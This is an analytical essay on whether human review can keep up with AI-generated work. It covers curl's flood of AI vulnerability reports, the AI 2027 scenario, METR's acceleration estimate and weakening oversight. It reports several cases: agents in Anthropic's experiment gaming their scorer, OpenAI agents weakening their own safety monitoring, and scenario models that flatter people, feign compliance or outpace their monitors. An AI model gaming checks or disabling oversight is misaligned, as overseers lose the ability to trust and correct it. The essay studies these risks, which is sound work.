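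Each report takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Better reports also make it riskier to reject any unread. In 2025, two reports a week with 5% valid yielded about five real vulnerabilities a year. The April rate of seven a week with 15% valid would yield about 55. Rejecting half of the reports unread would have missed two or three vulnerabilities in 2025, but would miss about 27 a year at the April rate.

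The maintainers nevertheless needed rest, and in July 2026 they accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Anyone else who found a flaw on July 1 had to wait until August 3 to report it. Such a delay is dangerous, even though serious flaws in curl are rare. In the autumn, one report of what Stenberg called a "rather significant flaw" led the project to bring forward its next release, which fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

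curl has since tried to share the work more widely. Since October 26, reporters have had to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, and only the more serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the serious level. Public handling doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets outsiders help with it. It also gives attackers a little longer to exploit each flaw before a fix is out. The team considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but a reporter can appeal to the organisations that keep the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and one of them would then list the flaw anyway.

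### Caps, deposits, reputation and proof

These limits affect honest heavy users and people with several accounts very differently:

| Limit | Honest heavy users | People who open more accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cap per person | must wait, however good their work is | get a new allowance with each account |
| Cap on open items per person | can continue as soon as reviewers finish an item | get more places in the queue |
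| Refundable deposit | tie up money and lose some of it on honest mistakes | gain nothing, because they pay for each item |
| Reputation score | earn trust through their record | can abandon a bad record |
| Proof before submission | can send as much as they can prove | gain nothing |

A monthly cap would have worked badly for curl. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person. At two reports a month, Aisle would have needed at least 17 and a half months to submit them, while someone with 20 accounts could have sent 40 bad reports a month. False accounts are less useful on arXiv, where researchers usually want credit under their own names.

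curl does have a cap for code changes. In October it lowered the cap to two open pull requests per contributor. This is easier on good contributors than a monthly limit, because they can submit again as soon as a reviewer finishes with one of their changes. It also stops any one person from filling the queue.

Deposits would act on the submitter's expected profit. If a submitter has a probability p of being right, a valid report earns a reward B, and the project keeps a deposit F when the report is invalid, then

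expected gain = p × B − (1 − p) × F

Curl's average reward was $1,150, so a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $58 to its sender. AI had made reports almost effortless to write, so guessing was profitable. A deposit of just over $60, forfeited if the report was wrong, would have removed that profit, while a reporter with a 15% chance of being right would still have expected to make about $120.

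Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings might not pay. Ending the rewards sets B to zero without that administration. But it doesn't deter people who report flaws for recognition or because they believe they are helping.

A reputation score works only if a bad record is hard to discard. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report, but Stenberg found this mostly pointless against new users, who could open another account the next week. A strict minimum score would stop them, but it would also exclude honest newcomers. Since January, arXiv has made new identities harder to obtain by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. It also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), a suspension requires "incontrovertible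 evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. The penalty therefore catches careless authors but misses those who submit tidy papers with little substance.

Requiring proof up front shifts some of the work to the submitter. Singh (2025) reports that arXiv now accepts review articles and position papers in computer science only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv lacks the resources to do such thorough checks itself. The rule reduces its moderators' work but relies on other people to do the reviewing. curl can automate more of the proof, since a pull request has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a person spends time on it.

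Proof becomes a weaker filter when AI can produce it cheaply. A reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported flaw, used to take a skilled person considerable effort. Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, at the project's own request and with reproducers, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes. The team's verdicts were:

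| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to a real defect, but only five were security problems. A reproducer can show that the program misbehaves, but a person still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the fault. One finding was completely wrong, and according to Stenberg, following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. With a $60 deposit per report, Anthropic would have paid $2,700 in advance and lost $2,400, mostly for reporting genuine bugs as security problems.

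### Limits inside a company

arXiv and curl receive work from people who don't pay for the checking. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, staff time to sort them came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. An outsider who runs such a scan pays only the $315.

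A company that owns the agents and employs the reviewers pays for both, so it doesn't need deposits, and it can pause agents when reviewers reach their limit. But a similar problem can arise between departments. If a product team gets the credit for its agents' output while a separate security team has to check it, the product team has little reason to limit that output. A cap on each agent wouldn't help much, because a user can start another agent even more easily than an outsider can open another account. The company would have to limit each team's total output or the length of the shared queue.

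A company that pauses its agents also bears the delay itself, whereas the author bears most of the delay when arXiv holds back a third paper. This gives the company's managers a reason, which arXiv's moderators don't have, to raise the limit. That is an advantage if the changes are harmless, since an outside gatekeeper may be too willing to make others wait. It is dangerous where customers would bear most of the loss, as with StrongDM's access-control software.

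Requiring proof is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, because a company can refuse any change submitted without it. For example, it could require an agent to demonstrate a fault before proposing a fix, and then to show that the fix removes the fault. This would spare reviewers the invented problems that overwhelmed curl in 2025, but they would still have to decide which of many real faults to fix first, which has been curl's problem since then.

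## Automated AI research and the forecast that review will be dropped

A company can require a coding agent to reproduce a bug before anyone spends time on the fix, but an agent doing AI research often can't offer such clear evidence. It may propose a training method that works on a small model but fails on a large one, so somebody has to judge whether the idea is worth a week on expensive chips. Forecasts of automated AI research involve thousands of such agents, far more than people could follow, which raises the question of whether developers will keep reviewing their work.

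### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses its models mainly to speed up its own research.

| Date in the scenario | Agents at work | Speed of algorithmic progress | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | a team for every researcher | 3 times normal | manage their teams |
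| March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best coders at 30 times human speed | 4 times | manage the copies and choose research directions |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies | 10 times | give high-level feedback and try to keep up |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | 50 times | barely follow, much like a board of directors |

Algorithmic progress means better methods of training and running models, not more computing power. In the scenario, about half of normal AI progress comes from algorithmic progress, so the tenfold rate in June speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

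By April 2027 in the scenario, people need several days to check what the newest model does in one day. If checking each copy's daily work took one person three days, a staff of 3,000 who did nothing else could cover 1,000 copies, or 0.4% of the 250,000 running in June. OpenBrain therefore has an older model monitor the newer one, and people look at a small fraction of the output.

In June, the company would still lose half its research speed without people. Some are valuable for what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. Others slow the work down by micromanaging their agents.

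*AI 2027* is a detailed guess, and its numbers depend on assumptions about chips and future models. When it appeared, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later, and they thought the pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster.

### How fast AI research is moving now

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

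METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's rate of model improvement has increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

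A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model, contributes part of the progress and hasn't sped up, so the part that comes from research must be growing roughly two to three times as fast as before. Research in turn needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

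speed of research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute fixed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times to account for easy ideas running out, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but this agreement is weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

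If Cotra's estimate is right, people can't still be checking work the way they used to. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is impossible while any unaccelerated step takes more than a tenth of the original time. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. If work other than coding had once taken half the time and remained a strict limit, output could at most have doubled. He concludes that human time per line, including review, has probably fallen a great deal. Kwa presents this as his personal opinion and says some colleagues disagree.

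There is also disagreement about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more of this compute, and if that purchase is counted separately from AI's contribution, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

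Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. But the redactions also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). The public therefore can't tell whether METR considered human review a bottleneck, or how much review remains.

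The comparison with *AI 2027* depends on which measure of speed is used. Cotra puts the speedup in research progress in October 2026 at two to three times, which is at or just below the threefold speedup that the scenario gives for January 2027. Mowshowitz reads METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario.

### Results that a score can check

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did a whole piece of research by themselves. The subject was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) scores each teaching method by the share of the gap it closes:

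gap recovered = (strong model after teaching − weak teacher)/(best possible strong model − weak teacher)

If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model could at best reach 80%, a score of 0 means the strong model answers 60% correctly, and a score of 1 means it answers 80%.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23, or 64.6% in this example. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. After 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97, or 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If a human reviewer had spent one hour checking each hour of that work, at $100 an hour, the review would have cost $80,000, over four times as much as the research.

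The server made most of that checking unnecessary, but only for the question it scored. When the researchers tried the best method on new tasks, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale and used a simple scoring method, so the failure may be due more to the trial than to the idea. Still, a reviewer who looked only at the 0.97 would have greatly overestimated the method.

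Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Although they had chosen a problem with an unusually clear measure of success, they concluded that people still need to inspect the results and the methods.

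Many engineering tasks have checkable results. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a small training program that must still pass the same correctness checks. By April 2026 the average speed-up was about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. A reviewer hardly needs to read such a program if the checks are good. It is harder to decide whether a new training method makes a model more honest, because a model that has learned to appear honest may score as well as one that is honest.

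### The argument for dropping review

The forecast that human review will shrink or vanish rests on a short argument:

1. Waiting for human approval slows the developer that requires it.
2. A rival that skips the approval gains ground.
3. Models do well on routine work, so people come to trust them with more.
4. Developers therefore remove approval gates, or keep them for less and less of the work.

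Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment work at OpenAI, stated the competitive part of this argument precisely in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Christiano asked that alignment methods be competitive, so that an aligned system costs about as much and works about as well as an unaligned one. Otherwise, people who ignore the methods will get ahead unless everyone agrees to use them.

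Approval delay counts against a system under this requirement even if its model is just as capable, because customers and research teams care how soon they get the finished work. If a safe system needs a person to approve each step, its users have to pay the reviewer and wait while the agent sits idle. The reviewer's pay and the wait stay the same when the agent becomes faster and cheaper.

### What waiting costs

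How much an approval gate slows research depends on what else takes time. Suppose an agent needs two hours for one round of research and then waits an hour for approval before starting the next.

| One round of research | Rounds a day without the gate | With a one-hour wait | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours of agent work | 12 | 8 | 33% |
| The same work at 50 times the speed | 600 | 23 | 96% |
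| The same fast work plus a 10-hour experiment | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9% |

At the speeds in *AI 2027*, a wait for review that was once tolerable takes up nearly all the time. But many experiments can't run 50 times faster just because the agent thinks 50 times faster. In the last row, the agent spends most of the day waiting for chips, so another hour for review makes little difference. Review would add no delay if the reviewer could read the proposal while the experiment waited for chips.

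A company can also start other agents while one waits, so the losses in the table apply mainly to research in which each step depends on the last. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that helps to estimate the effect on a whole company:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If waiting for approval halved the useful labour of all agents and compute stayed the same, progress would fall by about 32%. This is a serious setback for a company in a race, but smaller than the 50% drop a manager might expect from seeing the agents idle.

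The first step of the argument is therefore true for quick work that needs no experiment, such as most code changes, but much weaker for large training runs. Chen and Stratton's data from ordinary software firms also support this step. After firms adopted agents, review took longer, and the number of finished tasks rose far less than the amount of code.

### What a rival gains

A developer with a lead can afford some delay. Suppose a rival is a certain number of months behind, skips review, and moves at the speed the leader would have without it. If neither speeds up further, then

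months until the rival catches up = lead in months/share of speed lost to review

If review slows a leader with a six-month lead by 10%, its rival would catch up after five years. If review slows the leader by 32%, the rival would catch up in about 19 months, and at 96%, in just over six months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival is two months by August 2027, and a 32% slowdown would erase it in about six months. All these times would be shorter if each advance sped up the next.

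The calculation also assumes that skipping review does not harm the rival. A rival that trains its next model on faulty data, or builds months of work on a wrong result, may lose more than it saved. That risk restrains developers only if the damage appears quickly and falls on the company that caused it.

There is less direct evidence that competition makes companies remove gates than the argument implies. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged code without required review because waiting slowed the team down, which would be true even without competitors. Anthropic replaced permission prompts after finding that users approved nearly all of them. In both cases, the volume of work was enough to explain the change. Competition has a clearer effect on outside review, since Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers.

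*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano was asking for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and that he thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The call for a pause fits the older requirement, because if nobody can make safe development as fast as unsafe development, the remaining option is an agreement that removes the advantage of being unsafe.

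### Trust from routine success

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers are at first reluctant to defer to their models, but become less so as the models build up a good record on short-term decisions. Similarly, Claude Code users let the agent run without approval more often as they gain experience.

Much of this trust is reasonable, but as with Meta's runbooks, a clean record can hide rare harm, and the amount of harm grows with the number of copies. Suppose one piece of work in 2,000 is seriously harmful. A team that checks 500 pieces has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may well decide that checking is a waste of time. If 250,000 copies then complete one piece each per day, about 125 seriously harmful pieces will be produced daily.

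The record also covers only the tasks people gave the model when they could still check its work, so managers have no record to go on when they trust it with work they can't check. The weak-to-strong agents did very well on a scored task, but their best method then failed to help a production model. In the scenario, OpenBrain's model becomes honest about well-defined machine learning questions, where its trainers can tell a true answer from a false one, but it keeps telling people what they want to hear about everything else.

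Good behaviour under review also doesn't show how a model would behave without it. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team can't tell from its model's conduct whether the model has learned the company's rules or is waiting for a better moment to break them. Such deliberate deception is speculative, but a model can undermine a check without a hidden plan. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

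There is therefore good support for the claim that trust in models will grow, which is all the forecast requires, but not for the claim that this trust will be justified.

### Goals, samples and AI assistants

The argument's conclusion doesn't follow if people can check less work, but more usefully. One reply is that they can stop reading individual pieces of work and concentrate on choosing goals and judging results. In Anthropic's middle scenario for the coming years, AI development becomes largely automated while people keep these two tasks.

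This role may shrink as well. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out badly, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. These results suggest that Claude is improving at the work that people would keep under this reply, but they don't show that it has better judgement in general, because Anthropic selected moments when the person had gone wrong.

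Checking samples of the work scales better than checking everything, since the sample can stay the same size while output grows. In the earlier example, 3,000 employees could check 1,000 copies' work each day. If they found nothing wrong, the share of bad work would be below about 0.3% by the 3/n rule. Among 250,000 copies, there could still be 750 bad pieces of work a day. A rare act of sabotage would probably escape such a sample, particularly if the model could make its work look good.

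People can also use AI to help with checking. *AI 2027* describes one method that doesn't require the reviewer to follow the work. The monitoring system gives a model the same problem twice, wiping its memory in between and describing the problem differently the second time. If the answers differ, a person investigates. Checking whether two answers match is much easier than checking a long calculation, but this method misses any error that the model makes both times.

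In the scenario, such help does not last. The older model can monitor its successor for a while, but by September that successor can no longer follow the next one. Each generation of assistants lets people keep up a little longer but leaves them understanding less of what they approve. Weak-to-strong supervision is an attempt to solve this problem, so Anthropic's experiment matters beyond its score. The experiment did not improve a production model, so the problem was still open in April 2026.

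### When chips are the tighter limit

Another reply is that computing power will limit AI research before human review does. In the scenario's September 2027, 300,000 copies working at 50 times human speed make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because they have too few chips for their experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, describes the dispute behind this figure. The scenario's answer to sceptics is that smarter researchers make better use of the chips they have. Sceptics respond that finding better ways to use the chips also requires experiments.

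Scarce chips would make human review easier. Agents can write 10,000 proposals in a day, but if the company has room for only 100 large experiments, people need to read at most the top 100. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or a day's work for seven full-time reviewers. The company already has to choose which experiments to run, so having a person decide adds little delay. People would still control the most expensive steps, which may include the most dangerous ones, such as training a more capable model.

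It would not help with the huge numbers of small experiments that OpenBrain also runs each day, or with the code its agents change without waiting for chips. A harmful change to the training software could reach a large experiment whose written proposal looked fine. Tadepalli expects companies to buy more research compute as their agents improve, so the advantage may not last either. Tadepalli concludes that governments should consider restricting research compute. Such a limit would slow every developer and might give reviewers time to catch up.

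### Incidents and common rules

Companies can also reinstate review requirements. One firm in Chen and Stratton's study began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. An incident, or legal liability for one, can immediately change a manager's decision about whether to require review. But neither can undo a disaster, and if a research model passes an undesirable behavior to its successor unnoticed, there may be no incident that anyone can trace.

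Some companies have promised to put human control first, even if their models get less done. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability and above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027.

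The code directly conflicts with the forecast, since it accepts that a model will sometimes do less than a rival's. But the power to stop a model doesn't require anyone to approve its actions beforehand, and it helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A developer could keep every promise in the draft while nobody reads most of what its agents do.

One company's promise also leaves its rivals free to move faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is closer to a common rule. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

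If those standards required real human review of certain research decisions, none of the six would lose ground to the others by complying. Auditors could measure how long reviewers spend on each decision and how many planted errors they catch. But the commitments are voluntary and don't bind Chinese developers.

Rules also need a trigger that works in time. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met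 the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. When a company judges for itself whether it has reached a threshold, reasonable people can disagree for months while the work continues.

### Approval in 1.2 seconds

An organization can keep requiring human approval after people have stopped reviewing what they approve. The American health insurer Cigna is a clear example from before AI agents. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) of ProPublica report in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the company's software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay and, when the two didn't match, sent the claim to a doctor to confirm the refusal.

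Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the same decisions would have taken 50,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign off 50 claims in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna couldn't let the software decide alone. Each refusal carried a doctor's name, and patients couldn't tell from the letter that the doctor hadn't read their file. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests, and pointed out that it affected only payment, after patients had received their care.

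Cigna saved money when its doctors confirmed refusals, while patients had to pay or appeal. A software company, however, usually suffers when its reviewers approve bad code, so it has some reason to want careful reviewers. That incentive is weaker where most of the harm falls on others, as it could with a dangerous model.

In AI research, having people approve changes without reading them could be worse than openly automating approval. Managers who know that no person reads a change may invest in tests, limits on what agents can access, and gradual release. If the records show a human approval for every change, the same managers may think they already have a safeguard. A record of the time spent on each decision would have exposed Cigna's practice immediately.

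### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act tries to require more than a signature from human overseers. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

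Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A doctor who confirms 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file could hardly meet this standard. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of decisions per person. An organisation could train its reviewers well and give them full authority to overrule the system, then send them so many cases that they never use that authority. A regulator would have to base its case on the word "effectively", and would need records of reviewers' workload and of planted-error tests to make it convincing.

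European privacy law offers some precedent for checking whether a human sign-off reflects real review. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidance that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

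The Act's duties for high-risk systems were to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow their agents' research in September 2027, three months before the first of these dates.

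Even then, Article 14 would not apply to most automated AI research. Coding and research agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act generally exempts research and development on a system before it reaches the market. Article 14 will require a European employer to provide effective human oversight of software that ranks job applicants, but will not require the same of an AI developer whose agents design its next model.
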